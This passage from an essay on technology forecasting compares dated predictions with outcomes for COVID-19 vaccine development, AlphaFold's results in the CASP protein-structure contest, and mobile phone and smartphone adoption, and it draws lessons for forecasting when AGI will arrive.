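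Official targets were mostly too optimistic, especially about the number of doses. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up vaccine development, aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The country reached that total around the end of April. In September 2020, President Trump promised 100 million doses by the end of the year. Officials later projected that 20 million people would have had a dose by then, but only about three million had, a shortfall Fauci admitted (Fortune, 2021). Even in December, when the first vaccines were nearly ready, the programme's chief scientist expected AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson to supply a combined 150 to 200 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 (Fortune, 2020). Johnson & Johnson supplied about 20 million, and the FDA never authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine.

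So the promoters were roughly right about when a vaccine would exist, but wrong about how fast it would reach people. Applying the same discount for hype to both forecasts would have made the delivery forecast more accurate but the development forecast less accurate.

In the table, a forecast that names only a month counts as the middle of that month, and ratios are approximate.

| Forecaster and source | Date of forecast | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
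|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in Bloomberg Businessweek | 25 May 2020 | When will the US have distributed enough doses for 25 million people? | 9% by 31 March 2021; even odds about January 2022 | Early February 2021 | 0.43 |
| 28 vaccine experts, in Kish | June–July 2020 | When will a field study of at least 5,000 people report? | March 2021 | 9 November 2020 | 0.51 |
| The same experts | June–July 2020 | When can those at highest risk in the US or Canada get a vaccine? | March/April 2021 | Mid-December 2020 | 0.61 |
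| The same experts | June–July 2020 | When can the general public there get one? | September/October 2021 | April 2021 in the US | 0.64 |
| Monthly panel, in McAndrew and colleagues | 30 June 2020 | When will the US or EU first approve a vaccine, by any route? | May 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 0.51 |
| Monthly panel | September 2020 | When will the US give emergency authorisation? | January 2021 | 11 December 2020 | 0.67 |
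| Monthly panel | August 2020 | When will the US give standard approval? | July 2021 | 23 August 2021 | 1.1 |
| Monthly panel | September 2020 | The same | October 2021 | 23 August 2021 | 0.86 |
| Hypermind, in Kahn | 15 July 2020 | Will the FDA approve a vaccine in 2020? | Just under one in three | Emergency authorisation on 11 December | No single date |
| Metaculus | 2020 | When will 10 million people have had a vaccine? | 8 September 2021 | 30 January 2021 | Below 1 |
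| Center for Global Development | October 2020 | When will a strict regulator have a vaccine it can approve? | Even odds by the end of April 2021 | 2 December 2020 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| AstraZeneca, in Kahn | July 2020 | When can deliveries of hundreds of millions of doses begin, if the vaccine works? | By the end of September 2020 | First authorised on 30 December 2020 | Above 2 |
| Operation Warp Speed, in *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* | May 2020 | When will it deliver 300 million doses? | By January 2021 | About the end of April 2021 | 1.3 |

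Nearly all the independent forecasters expected a vaccine later than it arrived, and they were off by similar amounts. But they were all forecasting the same pandemic, reading the same news and quoting the same experts. If the Pfizer trial had failed, most of them would have looked right. The table is good evidence that people underestimated this one technology, but it counts as a single case, as did the eighteen executives' promises about self-driving cars.

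### What moved the forecasts

The superforecasters became more hopeful within a week. On May 18 they gave a 51% chance that the country would have to wait until April 2022 or longer, and on May 25 they gave it 37%. During that week, Moderna released its first encouraging results in people, and the US government signed a vaccine deal with AstraZeneca. The timing suggests a connection, but the published forecast doesn't confirm one.

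The link is clearer in July, when Moderna reported that its vaccine had produced antibodies in early tests. A flurry of trading on Hypermind followed, and the odds of approval in 2020, once below one in five, rose to nearly one in three.

AstraZeneca paused its trial on 8 September after a volunteer fell ill, and Good Judgment dates a turn toward pessimism about early availability to the same day. But after the president said that a vaccine might be ready before the November election, the monthly panel moved its date for emergency authorisation about a month earlier and its date for standard approval three months later. Its members apparently expected the FDA to use emergency authorisation and take longer over standard approval. One of them had written in June that the pressure on the agency would be "enormous".

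Pfizer's announcement on 9 November settled the main question. Four days later, Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* gave February 2021 as the median date for ten million people to have had a vaccine with more than 75% efficacy. Forecasters could also be too optimistic. The same page gives January 2021 as their median date for non-emergency approval, which came seven months later.

Dattani describes the superforecasters' probability as rising from 5% in May to 70% in September and 98% in December, and asks whether they should have seen the good news coming. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, the expected upward and downward revisions should cancel out, taking into account both their size and their likelihood. An estimate that starts at 9% should therefore climb to 98% at most about one time in eleven (0.09 ÷ 0.98). Either there was an unusual run of good news or the starting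 figure was too low, and to tell which, we have to look at what made the vaccines fast.

### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries the instructions cells use to build proteins. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain mRNA that codes for the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. Tiny particles of fat enclose the mRNA. The recipient's cells build the spike, and the immune system learns to attack it. To make a vaccine against another virus, the manufacturer changes the mRNA sequence and keeps most of the rest of the process. *mRNA and Adenoviral Vector Vaccine Platforms Utilized in COVID-19 Vaccines* adds that the fat particles themselves stimulate the immune system, so the vaccine needs no separate ingredient to do that.

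Moderna and US government scientists finalized their vaccine's sequence on 13 January, two days after the virus's genome was published, and the first volunteer was injected on 16 March. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* explains that the scientists could choose a target that fast because researchers had already studied the spike proteins of two related viruses, SARS and MERS. Work on MERS had shown that changing two of the spike's amino acids would hold it in the right shape, and both companies used this technique.

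A vaccine normally goes through a small first trial phase to test safety and dose, a larger second phase, and a third phase with tens of thousands of people to test whether it prevents disease. Companies usually finish one phase before paying for the next, since most candidates fail. In 2020 they overlapped the phases and made doses during the trials, according to *Lessons from a crisis*. Moderna started its third phase on 27 July, just over four months after its first injection.

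Companies that overlap the stages of development or build production lines early lose more money if the vaccine fails. Governments took on much of that risk. Pfizer turned down American money for development, but it had an advance US order worth nearly $2 billion. Public money removed the financial reason to wait, though it didn't speed up the biology.

The last cause was a grim one. A vaccine trial can't report until enough of its volunteers catch the disease. If it needs N cases, has n people in the placebo group, and a fraction r of them fall ill each month, the wait in months is roughly

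t = N / (n × r)

Pfizer's trial, with about 43,000 volunteers, ended after 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which was about the same size. That gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Cases accumulated quickly because the trial ran into the autumn wave in the United States. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same number of cases would have taken ten times as long.

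### What people could have known in spring 2020

By the end of May, the sequence, the first human trial, the earlier spike research, the plans to overlap phases and the public money were all public knowledge. Dattani adds that the virus mutated slowly, that most patients cleared it on their own, and that vaccines against other coronaviruses already existed for animals. In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* gave reasons a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, though even 17 months proved too long. One reason was that vaccines had earned companies little, so universities held many promising ideas that needed only money.

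Nobody could know in May that the vaccines would work so well. No regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine. *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* describes another worry, that some earlier SARS and MERS vaccine candidates had made lung disease worse. Adrian Hill, a leader of the Oxford project, also warned that month that his trial had a 50% chance of giving no result, because the virus was fading in Britain.

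By a rough calculation, most of the superforecasters' pessimism was about the schedule, not about whether a vaccine would work. The McGill experts gave the first large trial a 60% chance of success. If the superforecasters had used that figure, their 9% would imply only a 15% chance (0.09 ÷ 0.6) that the trial, the authorisation and 50 million doses would all come in time, given a vaccine that worked. With several candidates in development, the chance that at least one worked was presumably higher, which would make the implied chance even lower. The schedule held real risks, as the missed official targets show, but people could have studied it, and 15% looks low even without hindsight.

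The usual explanation for the overly slow forecasts is that forecasters relied on how long past vaccines had taken. The fastest on most lists in 2020 was the mumps vaccine, which Maurice Hilleman developed at Merck in about four years in the 1960s. Vaccines took more than ten years on average, and the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that their forecasters used such figures because they lacked better data, and Dattani suspects the same of the superforecasters. She adds that experts were trying to manage expectations.

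*A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) gives a common expert estimate of 12 to 18 months. Forecasters had started from ten years and lowered their estimates most of the way to the actual development time, but they still overestimated it.

The record left out the reasons for the delays. Many of those years went into finding money, waiting for one phase to end before planning the next, and waiting for enough cases to occur in trials, and a pandemic shortens all of these. The record also left out influenza. A new flu strain spread in April 2009, and the FDA licensed vaccines against it that September, because manufacturers only had to put the new strain into an existing process. Developing an mRNA vaccine was more like updating a flu vaccine than developing the mumps vaccine, except that nobody had yet shown that the mRNA process worked.

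But a list of successful vaccines also leaves out the failures. Researchers had worked on HIV for more than thirty years without producing a vaccine. In May 2020, a forecaster who read this history fairly would have predicted a shorter development time if a vaccine worked, and a serious chance that none would.

### When the clock starts

Almost every fast arrival is open to the objection that the technology had already been in development for years. Scientists had studied coronaviruses for fifty years and mRNA vaccines for a decade, as *Monkey pox* points out, and the first experiments injecting mRNA into animals date from around 1990. Small companies such as Moderna, BioNTech and CureVac had worked on the technology for more than ten years without bringing a vaccine to market, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*. On this view, the vaccine took thirty years and looks fast only because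 people count from January 2020, when most of the work was already done.

The objection holds for one popular comparison, between the eleven months the COVID-19 vaccines took and the usual ten years. That comparison overstates the speed-up, because the ten years often include early research of the kind that had already been done for COVID-19.

The earlier research doesn't affect the lateness ratios, though, because they are measured from the day of the forecast. The superforecasters were asked how much longer the wait would be from May 2020, and they could take the previous thirty years of research into account. They still expected more than twice the actual wait. If past work makes a quick finish likely, that was a reason to forecast an earlier date, and leaving it out is part of the error.

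We should also expect long preparation behind any technology that arrives early. The Wrights had Lilienthal's gliders and Chanute's survey to build on. Outsiders often fail to notice when the preparation has become sufficient, and this was especially hard to notice with mRNA. In 2019 a sceptic could have said, correctly, that three companies had spent a decade on it and had no vaccine on the market, but that record would have been a poor guide to the next two years.

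The objection does limit what the case can support. The case shows that the last stage of development can be quick once the necessary pieces exist, but it gives no reason to expect a technology to arrive quickly when they are missing. Decades of research in many fields have not yet produced the intended technology, so a long research history alone doesn't show that a technology is close.

AGI has about seventy years of research behind it, so its arrival date depends on how much work remains. In May 2020, people could list the remaining steps for a vaccine: finish the trials, get authorisation and make the doses. Any of these could have failed, but none required a new scientific idea. Researchers have no such agreed list for AGI, so the vaccine is a weaker guide to when AGI will arrive than the speed of the vaccine's development alone would suggest.

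## AlphaFold: the evidence of a repeated scientific contest

Nobody in 2018 could have listed the steps that remained in protein structure prediction, so in that respect it is more like AGI than the vaccines were. Its progress is also unusually well documented, because researchers have tested their methods in the same contest every two years since 1994. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted about two thirds of the test structures roughly as accurately as experiments can measure them.

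### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and what it does depends largely on that shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years and require equipment worth millions of dollars. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the shape, so in principle a computer could work it out. But there are far too many possible shapes to try one by one. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites an estimate by Cyrus Levinthal that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes.

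The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers send teams only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out but not published, or will soon work out. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors then compare with the laboratory results. Because no team has seen these results, none can adjust its method to fit them. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that 97 groups submitted over 67,000 predictions in 2020.

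The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and count how many amino acids are close to where they should be:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. If the four percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. A random guess scores about 20, a prediction with the right overall shape scores about 50, and one with nearly all the details correct scores over 90. The laboratory structures contain errors too, so even a perfect method would be unlikely to score 100.

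### Scores from 1994 to 2020

Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives the best team's median score across all proteins as 47 in the first contest and about 60 by 2002, after which it stopped rising. The hardest proteins, a category called free modelling, resemble no known structure. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best team's scores on these for the last three contests in the table. CASP publishes a different series, which is higher because it averages the best predictions regardless of which team made them.

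| Contest | Best team's median, all proteins | Best team's median, hardest proteins | Average of the best predictions, hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP1, 1994 | 47 | – | – |
| CASP5, 2002 | About 60 | – | – |
| CASP12, 2016 | – | About 40 | 52.9 |
| CASP13, 2018 | – | Just under 60 | 65.7 |
| CASP14, 2020 | 92.4 | 87.0 | – |

DeepMind entered the contest for the first time in 2018 and won with the first AlphaFold. The best team's median score on the hardest proteins rose by almost 20 points that year and by more than 27 in 2020.

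The date of arrival depends on what score counts as a solution. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise the contest, write that a score above 50 usually means the backbone is folded correctly. By that standard, they say, the 2018 results had already solved the classical version of the problem for most proteins. But hardly anyone called it solved until the announcement in 2020, when the predictions were accurate enough to compete with experiments.

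### AlQuraishi's forecasts

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered his own system in the 2018 contest, discussed the results that December in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He estimated that the field had advanced about 1.8 times as far as it usually had between recent contests. If that trend continued, he wrote, then "perhaps" in two more contests, or four years, the average score on the hardest proteins would reach about 85 and people could call the prediction of a protein's overall shape solved. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also called a solution "conceivable within ~5 years".

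This forecast passes the test for a fast-arrival case, though only just. An informed person published it beforehand with a date and a score that anyone can check, but "perhaps" is not a probability. AlphaFold 2's median of 87.0 on the hardest proteins came after one contest instead of two, so the lateness ratio is 0.5. If he thought the trend would probably break, his middle estimate was later than 2022 and the ratio is lower still. (A contest held every two years is a coarse clock. A forecast of "two contests" can't turn out slightly early, and one contest early is the smallest surprise it can register.)

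People often quote a more striking version of the forecast. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written after the 2020 results, AlQuraishi restated his old forecast as a median score between 70 and 90 at the 2022 contest. He then said that in 2018 he had expected scores above 90 on most proteins to take another ten years, until the late 2020s. Taking 2028 as the date would give a ratio of 0.2. But he says he never wrote this expectation down, so it has the same weakness as Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast. It is more believable than most such recollections because he was correcting people who had praised his 2018 post for getting it right.

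His surprise is better documented. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that it had reached a median score of about 80. A few days later he learned that it was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never expected to see science move so fast.

He had sensibly cautioned in 2018 that DeepMind could be new to the field only once, so its engineers might not produce a second jump of the same size, but the second jump was larger. Adding the 2018 gain to the 2018 score would have given a forecast of just under 80 on the hardest proteins for 2020, less than ten points too low. This still isn't a good rule. It would have predicted no progress at all for most of the decade before 2012, and it would have been wrong for the years just after that.

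AlQuraishi also noted that his forecast was about right for everybody else. He says he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and the second-best team in 2020 was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. He seems to have judged the field's speed well but not foreseen what one group would do. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough comes. AlQuraishi didn't foresee this one, even though he was much closer to those people than a newspaper reader in 1903 was to the Wrights.

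### Other expectations from the field

Few other researchers seem to have published forecasts with dates. In January 2020, ten months before the results, the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* said that systems which go from sequence to structure entirely by deep learning "may be on the horizon but are at present still immature". AlphaFold 2 was roughly such a system. But "on the horizon" could mean one year or fifteen, so there is no ratio to calculate.

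In 2008 the contest's organisers added a category for refining rough predictions, because they assumed that reaching atomic accuracy would require simulating the physical forces between atoms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the 2020 results suggest this assumption was wrong, since no refined model came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. It is a good example of the error Branwen describes, in which people judge a technology by the difficulty of one approach to it. AlQuraishi says he too might have thought such accuracy impossible without physics.

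Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". DeepMind included the remark in its announcement and others have often repeated it, but he made it after the event and named nobody who had predicted a later date.

Some optimists were early by more than a decade. *The protein folding problem* (2007), an article whose subtitle asks when it will be solved, said that structure prediction had "now become quite good". In August 2008, *Science* ran a feature headed "Problem Solved* (*sort of)", according to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*. Scores had already been flat for years and stayed flat for several more. Neither the article nor the headline can be turned into a ratio, but a sceptic would have been right to discount them in 2008 and wrong to discount AlQuraishi in the same way in 2018.

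### What made the jump possible

AlphaFold relied on a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories had deposited about 170,000 structures by 2020. It also used databases of protein sequences from many species. These databases were far larger because sequencing is much cheaper than determining a structure.

Those sequences contain indirect information about shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may make the protein work badly until a second mutation changes the other to match. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can line up related sequences from many species, find positions that vary together, and infer that they are close in space.

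Academic groups had developed this idea over the seven years before the 2018 contest, first with statistics and then with deep neural networks. They mostly predicted whether two amino acids touched. The first AlphaFold predicted a range of probable distances for each pair, then adjusted the protein's whole shape to fit those distances as closely as possible.

AlphaFold 2 replaced most of this. Its network works directly on the related sequences instead of on a statistical summary. It uses *attention*, a technique that lets a network learn which parts of its input to weigh most heavily at each step. It passes information back and forth between the sequences and a table of amino acid pairs, improving its estimate each time, and then outputs three-dimensional positions. DeepMind trained all these stages together, so training could use an error in the final shape to correct any of them.

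Money and organisation mattered too. DeepMind spent four years on AlphaFold, and the final training ran for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a lot for a university but modest for an AI company. In 2018 the team had only about ten researchers, compared with perhaps a few hundred in universities. AlQuraishi thought that two academic groups, led by Jinbo Xu and Yang Zhang, together knew enough by 2018 to build something that might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. They hadn't combined their methods because teams kept their work secret until each contest ended.

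As with the vaccines, the preparation was long and mostly public. But the archive of protein structures doesn't explain the timing. AlQuraishi had noted that new structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, and every competitor could download the same ones. The field needed a better way to learn from them, and he argues that this is why nobody could predict when the solution would come. Competent people know what an engineering problem requires, but the path to solving a scientific problem is unknown and may take a year or a century to find. AGI timelines contain a good deal of this scientific uncertainty, so AlphaFold is a better reason than the vaccines to widen them.

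### What AlphaFold solved and what it did not

AlphaFold 2 predicts the resting shape of a single protein chain, given enough related sequences. Only five of its 93 predictions in the 2020 contest scored below 70, and AlQuraishi attributes all five low scores to floppy proteins or to chains whose shape depends on their neighbours. DeepMind turned this demonstration into a usable product within about twenty months, releasing predictions for nearly every catalogued protein by July 2022.

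Predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how the chain folds into it, which is the problem that gave protein folding its name. AlQuraishi said in 2020 that solving that problem might take 5, 10 or 100 years. Many proteins also move between several shapes as they work, and most act in groups.

He expected groups of proteins, known as complexes, to be easier to predict than single proteins had been, because the main scientific difficulty was over. That looked right in 2022, when the accuracy of the predicted contacts between chains almost doubled, according to CASP. Progress on complexes then slowed. In the 2024 contest, the best methods got the basic fold of every single-domain protein right, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* calls that problem "nearly solved", but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* is subtitled "Are We Making Progress?"

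CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau. It lists areas where deep learning still falls short, including antibodies bound to their targets, proteins that change shape, some membrane proteins, and very large assemblies. It also says deep learning is usually no better than older methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, "despite claims" that it had solved them. The organisers now look for proteins that AlphaFold 3, the latest version they mention, can't model well.

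The 2026 results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, including in the category for immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects from their predictions. First place shows that the team beat the other entrants, which could happen even if the field had stopped improving.

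Progress toward new drugs has been slower than progress on structures. Asked in 2020 whether AlphaFold would change drug discovery, AlQuraishi answered "most likely no" for the short term, because most of the cost comes later, in testing what a drug does in the body. The early stage also remains difficult, because designers need to know how a small molecule sits in a protein, and CASP says that deep learning predictions of this often fall short of experimental accuracy. Meng Xiangfei, one of the Tianjin team's leaders, says its models are already useful in screening antibody drugs, but screening is still a long way from an approved medicine. Anyone who forecast in 2020 that better structures would quickly produce new drugs was too optimistic, even though the structures had come early.

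The contest's organisers also choose its categories before they know the results, which makes it slightly harder to remember only the successes. Between 2018 and 2024, deep learning produced huge jumps in accuracy for single proteins and for complexes, but refinement stalled, and RNA, drug molecules and immune complexes remained difficult. AlphaFold's success was the best of these results, not a typical example of what AI does to a scientific problem.

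### Whether AlphaFold counts twice

Unlike flight and vaccines, AlphaFold is an AI advance, as are other milestones that came sooner than forecast, so a person estimating when AGI will arrive may already have taken it into account. In a survey for AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), experts named AlphaFold and the language model GPT-3 most often as the year's most impressive AI advance. Most forecasters who updated on AI progress after 2020 probably considered AlphaFold.

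An example shows how much counting AlphaFold twice can distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI will advance quickly at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks AlphaFold was twice as likely to happen in a world of quick progress as in a world of slow progress. The evidence doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the forecaster then finds AlphaFold on a list of technologies that arrived early and doubles the odds again, the chance rises to 50%, although nothing new has happened. Even the first doubling is too much if the forecaster has already updated on GPT-3, because the same advances in deep learning contributed to both.

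AlphaFold shows how well deep learning worked in 2020, but AlQuraishi's forecast also shows how far a well-placed expert can misjudge the date of a breakthrough. That error is new information even for a forecaster who has followed every AI result of the past decade, if they never compared the results with what specialists had expected. It belongs in a reference class of expert forecasts, alongside the vaccine experts' dates. The forecaster should use it to adjust how much they trust experts' dates, without counting AlphaFold's success a second time.

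This use of the case also has a problem, because protein folding was unusually well suited to AI. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker* lists three features that attracted Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder: a huge number of possibilities to search, over 100,000 known answers to learn from, and a clear measure of success. DeepMind picked the problem partly because these features made it look solvable. Matching people across most cognitive work has no archive of right answers and no agreed score, so an expert's error about protein folding may not carry over to forecasts of that goal.

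AlphaFold was also not much of a step toward a general system. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 leading general-purpose coding agents on proteins from the 2024 contest and barred them from using other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures. Without them it averaged 24.1, only a little better than guessing. Where the databases held no similar structure, the agents' average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. The ban makes the test artificial, because in ordinary use an agent could run AlphaFold. Still, six years after AlphaFold 2, general-purpose agents working without such tools could not match a specialised system at predicting protein structures.

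## Smartphones: the evidence of market forecasts and adoption curves

Engineers already knew how to build mobile phones when forecasters first had to predict their sales. The open question was how many people would pay for one, and for well over a decade most forecasters guessed far too low.

### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives a version of the best-known story, in which the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, in 1980 to expect only 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, counted 109.5 million in December 2000, about 39% of the population and about 122 times the forecast.

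The figure may well be genuine, but its origin is unclear. The Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion*, from August 1993, mentions "a consultant's study" without naming the consultant. Sheth and Sisodia, two business school professors writing a year or two later, credit AT&T's Bell Labs. Jeffrey Covell's company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, says that the cable television owner Craig McCaw found the number in 1981, in papers that AT&T had filed with the regulator. *The Development of Cellular Phones* calls it AT&T's prediction and dates it to 1983. These accounts could all describe one study, since AT&T might have filed a consultant's numbers as its own, but that study has not been traced. As with Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast, the people who reported the prediction already knew the outcome.

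(McCaw, incidentally, took 900,000 as good news. He applied for licences, used AT&T's data to persuade bankers to lend him money, and in 1993 agreed to sell AT&T the resulting company for $12.6 billion.)

The error looks much smaller in years. RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008) gives nearly 680,000 subscribers at the end of 1986, and Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*, dates the millionth to October 1987, so the industry must have passed 900,000 around the summer of 1987. If the forecast dates from 1980, the wait was seven years instead of twenty, a lateness ratio of about 0.35. If it dates from 1983, the ratio is 0.24. That is worse than the vaccine forecasts, but not wildly so. The number of subscribers grew by about 43% a year from then until the end of 2000, and

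1.43^13.4 ≈ 121

so an error of thirteen years in the date becomes an error of about 120 times in the volume.

In a better-documented forecast, Donald Porter, marketing director of the phone company Telephone and Data Systems, said in early 1984 that the US market would grow to "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century". The market reached that size around the end of 1988, for a ratio of about 0.3. This qualifies as a fast-arrival case if RCR Wireless quoted him correctly 24 years later. Like H. G. Wells on flight, Porter was an optimist, and his claim sounded boastful at the time.

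Forecasters didn't learn much from these mistakes. RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999) recalls that in late 1993 people in the industry joked about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were also too low. Analysts that year expected 25 million subscribers by 1997. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (1995), the country had passed 25 million by February 1995, after growing 40 to 50% a year for five years. Extending that growth from late 1993 would have put the 25 million mark in mid-1995.

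The telephone company GTE did better. Tech Monitor reports that GTE forecast, apparently in about 1991, 10 million subscribers by the end of 1992 and 40 million by the end of the decade. The 1992 forecast was close to the 11 million that industry figures in *Odlyzko on Broadband Adoption* give for that December. Subscriptions reached 40 million a few years earlier than GTE forecast.

Price explains much of the early pessimism. Many estimates assumed that only 1 or 2% of people would subscribe, which was reasonable when a handset cost $3,000 and service over $100 a month. About ten years later, Sheth and Sisodia found that the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100, and that companies gave many away to attract subscribers. But there were early signs of strong demand. Fogarty (1981), one of the regulator's commissioners, wrote that trials in Illinois had shown demand to be "substantially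 greater than previously anticipated".

### What the industry said about the iPhone

Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it that June. In between, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance" that it would get any significant market share. Gruber (2007) reprints a longer version of the remark, in which Ballmer puts the market at 1.3 billion phones and says Apple might get 2 or 3% of it.

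That would be 26 to 39 million phones a year. Fortune (2008) reported in October 2008 that Apple had shipped its ten millionth iPhone of the year, which would be about 1% of a market that size, so Ballmer's figure was too high at first. The iPhone later went well past 3%, but he had given no date. His term "market share" is also ambiguous. MacDailyNews (2008) reported a count by the research firm Canalys in which the iPhone already had 28% of US smartphone sales, a much smaller market than all phones.

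The other famous remarks are even vaguer. Fortune (2017) quotes Jim Balsillie, who ran BlackBerry's maker, denying in February 2007 that the iPhone was a "sea-change" for his product. The Register's *Ballmer* (2007) agreed with Ballmer that the iPhone would be a niche product. David Haskin of Computerworld magazine suggested that it might become "Apple's next Newton", a reference to the company's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Haskin was taking an outside view, and his reference class wasn't silly. But none of these people named a date. Other commentators were optimistic, including an analyst who told investors to buy Apple shares ahead of growth in 2009.

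### Forecasts of smartphone sales

Market researchers did publish dated numbers, which are easy to misread. RCR Wireless (2007) reported a forecast by the research firm IDC that shipments of "converged mobile devices", its term for smartphones, would pass 82 million in 2011. The actual number that year was 494 million, by IDC's count in *Idc smartphone computer tablet sales 2011*, so the forecast looks six times too low. But it covered only phones for business use. PalmInfocenter's *Converged Mobile Device Market Grows 42% in 2006* shows that IDC had already counted 80.5 million smartphones of all kinds in 2006, so 82 million as a total would have meant almost no growth in five years. (Definitions vary as well. Canalys' *64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006* (2007) gives the lower figure in its title for the same year.)

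Smartphone sales were growing fast before the iPhone existed. TMCnet's *Converged Mobile Device Shipments Hit New High, IDC Says* quotes an IDC analyst who noted that companies were shipping as many in a quarter as they had in a full year two years earlier. IDC's growth rate for 2006 was 42%. Extending it for five years gives

80.5 million × 1.42⁵ ≈ 465 million

for 2011, only 6% below the actual figure. Someone who had extended the trend in early 2007 would have been nearly right about smartphones as a whole, and could still have been quite wrong about Apple. The iPhone seems to have surprised people mainly by who won the market, and much less by how big the market became.

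Assuming that growth will continue is not a safe method in general, because growth eventually stops. In March 2012 IDC forecast that PC shipments would grow by about 8% a year through 2016. Starting from the 353 million PCs implied by its 2011 figures, shipments would have reached about 520 million in 2016. Gartner (2017), a rival firm, put actual shipments that year at 270 million.

In the table, a forecast that names only a year counts as the middle of that year.

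| Forecaster and source | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Lateness ratio | Error in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraced study for AT&T, in WatersTechnology and others | 1980 to 1983 | 900,000 US subscribers by 2000 | Passed about summer 1987 | 0.24 to 0.35 | 122 times too low |
| Porter, in RCR Wireless | Early 1984 | Over 2 million by the end of the century | Passed about the end of 1988 | 0.3 | 55 times too low |
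| GTE, in Tech Monitor | About 1991 | 40 million by the end of the decade | Passed about the end of 1996 | 0.65 | About 2 times too low |
| Analysts, in RCR Wireless | Late 1993 | 25 million by 1997 | Passed by February 1995 | 0.35 | About 2 times too low |
| IDC, in *Idc smartphone computer tablet sales 2011* | March 2012 | About 520 million PCs shipped in 2016 | 270 million | Not reached by 2016 | About 2 times too high |

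The four forecasts of mobile phone subscribers are for the same product in the same country, so they count as one case, as the vaccine forecasts did.

### Adoption curves and where they start

The share of people who use a new product usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while the product is expensive and unfamiliar, then quickly, then slowly again as the supply of new customers runs out. A common formula for this is the logistic curve,

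A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where A is the share of people using the product at time t, K is the share at which growth stops, m is the date when use reaches half of K, and r sets how steep the curve is. If everyone eventually adopts the product, going from 10% to 50% takes about 2.2/r years, and going from 1% to 10% takes about 2.4/r. So the stretch that hardly anyone notices is slightly longer than the one that everyone talks about.

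By rough estimates, the telephone took about forty years to get from 10% of American households to 50%, and electricity took about sixteen. Mobile phones took about eight. The FCC put adoption at 10% of consumers in 1995, and Converge Digest (2003) put it at 49% at the end of 2002. The internet took about five years. The White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* says nearly 54% of households had it in 2000. Smartphones took about four years, and reached half the country in 2012, judging by the blog post *The Spread of Technology since 1900*.

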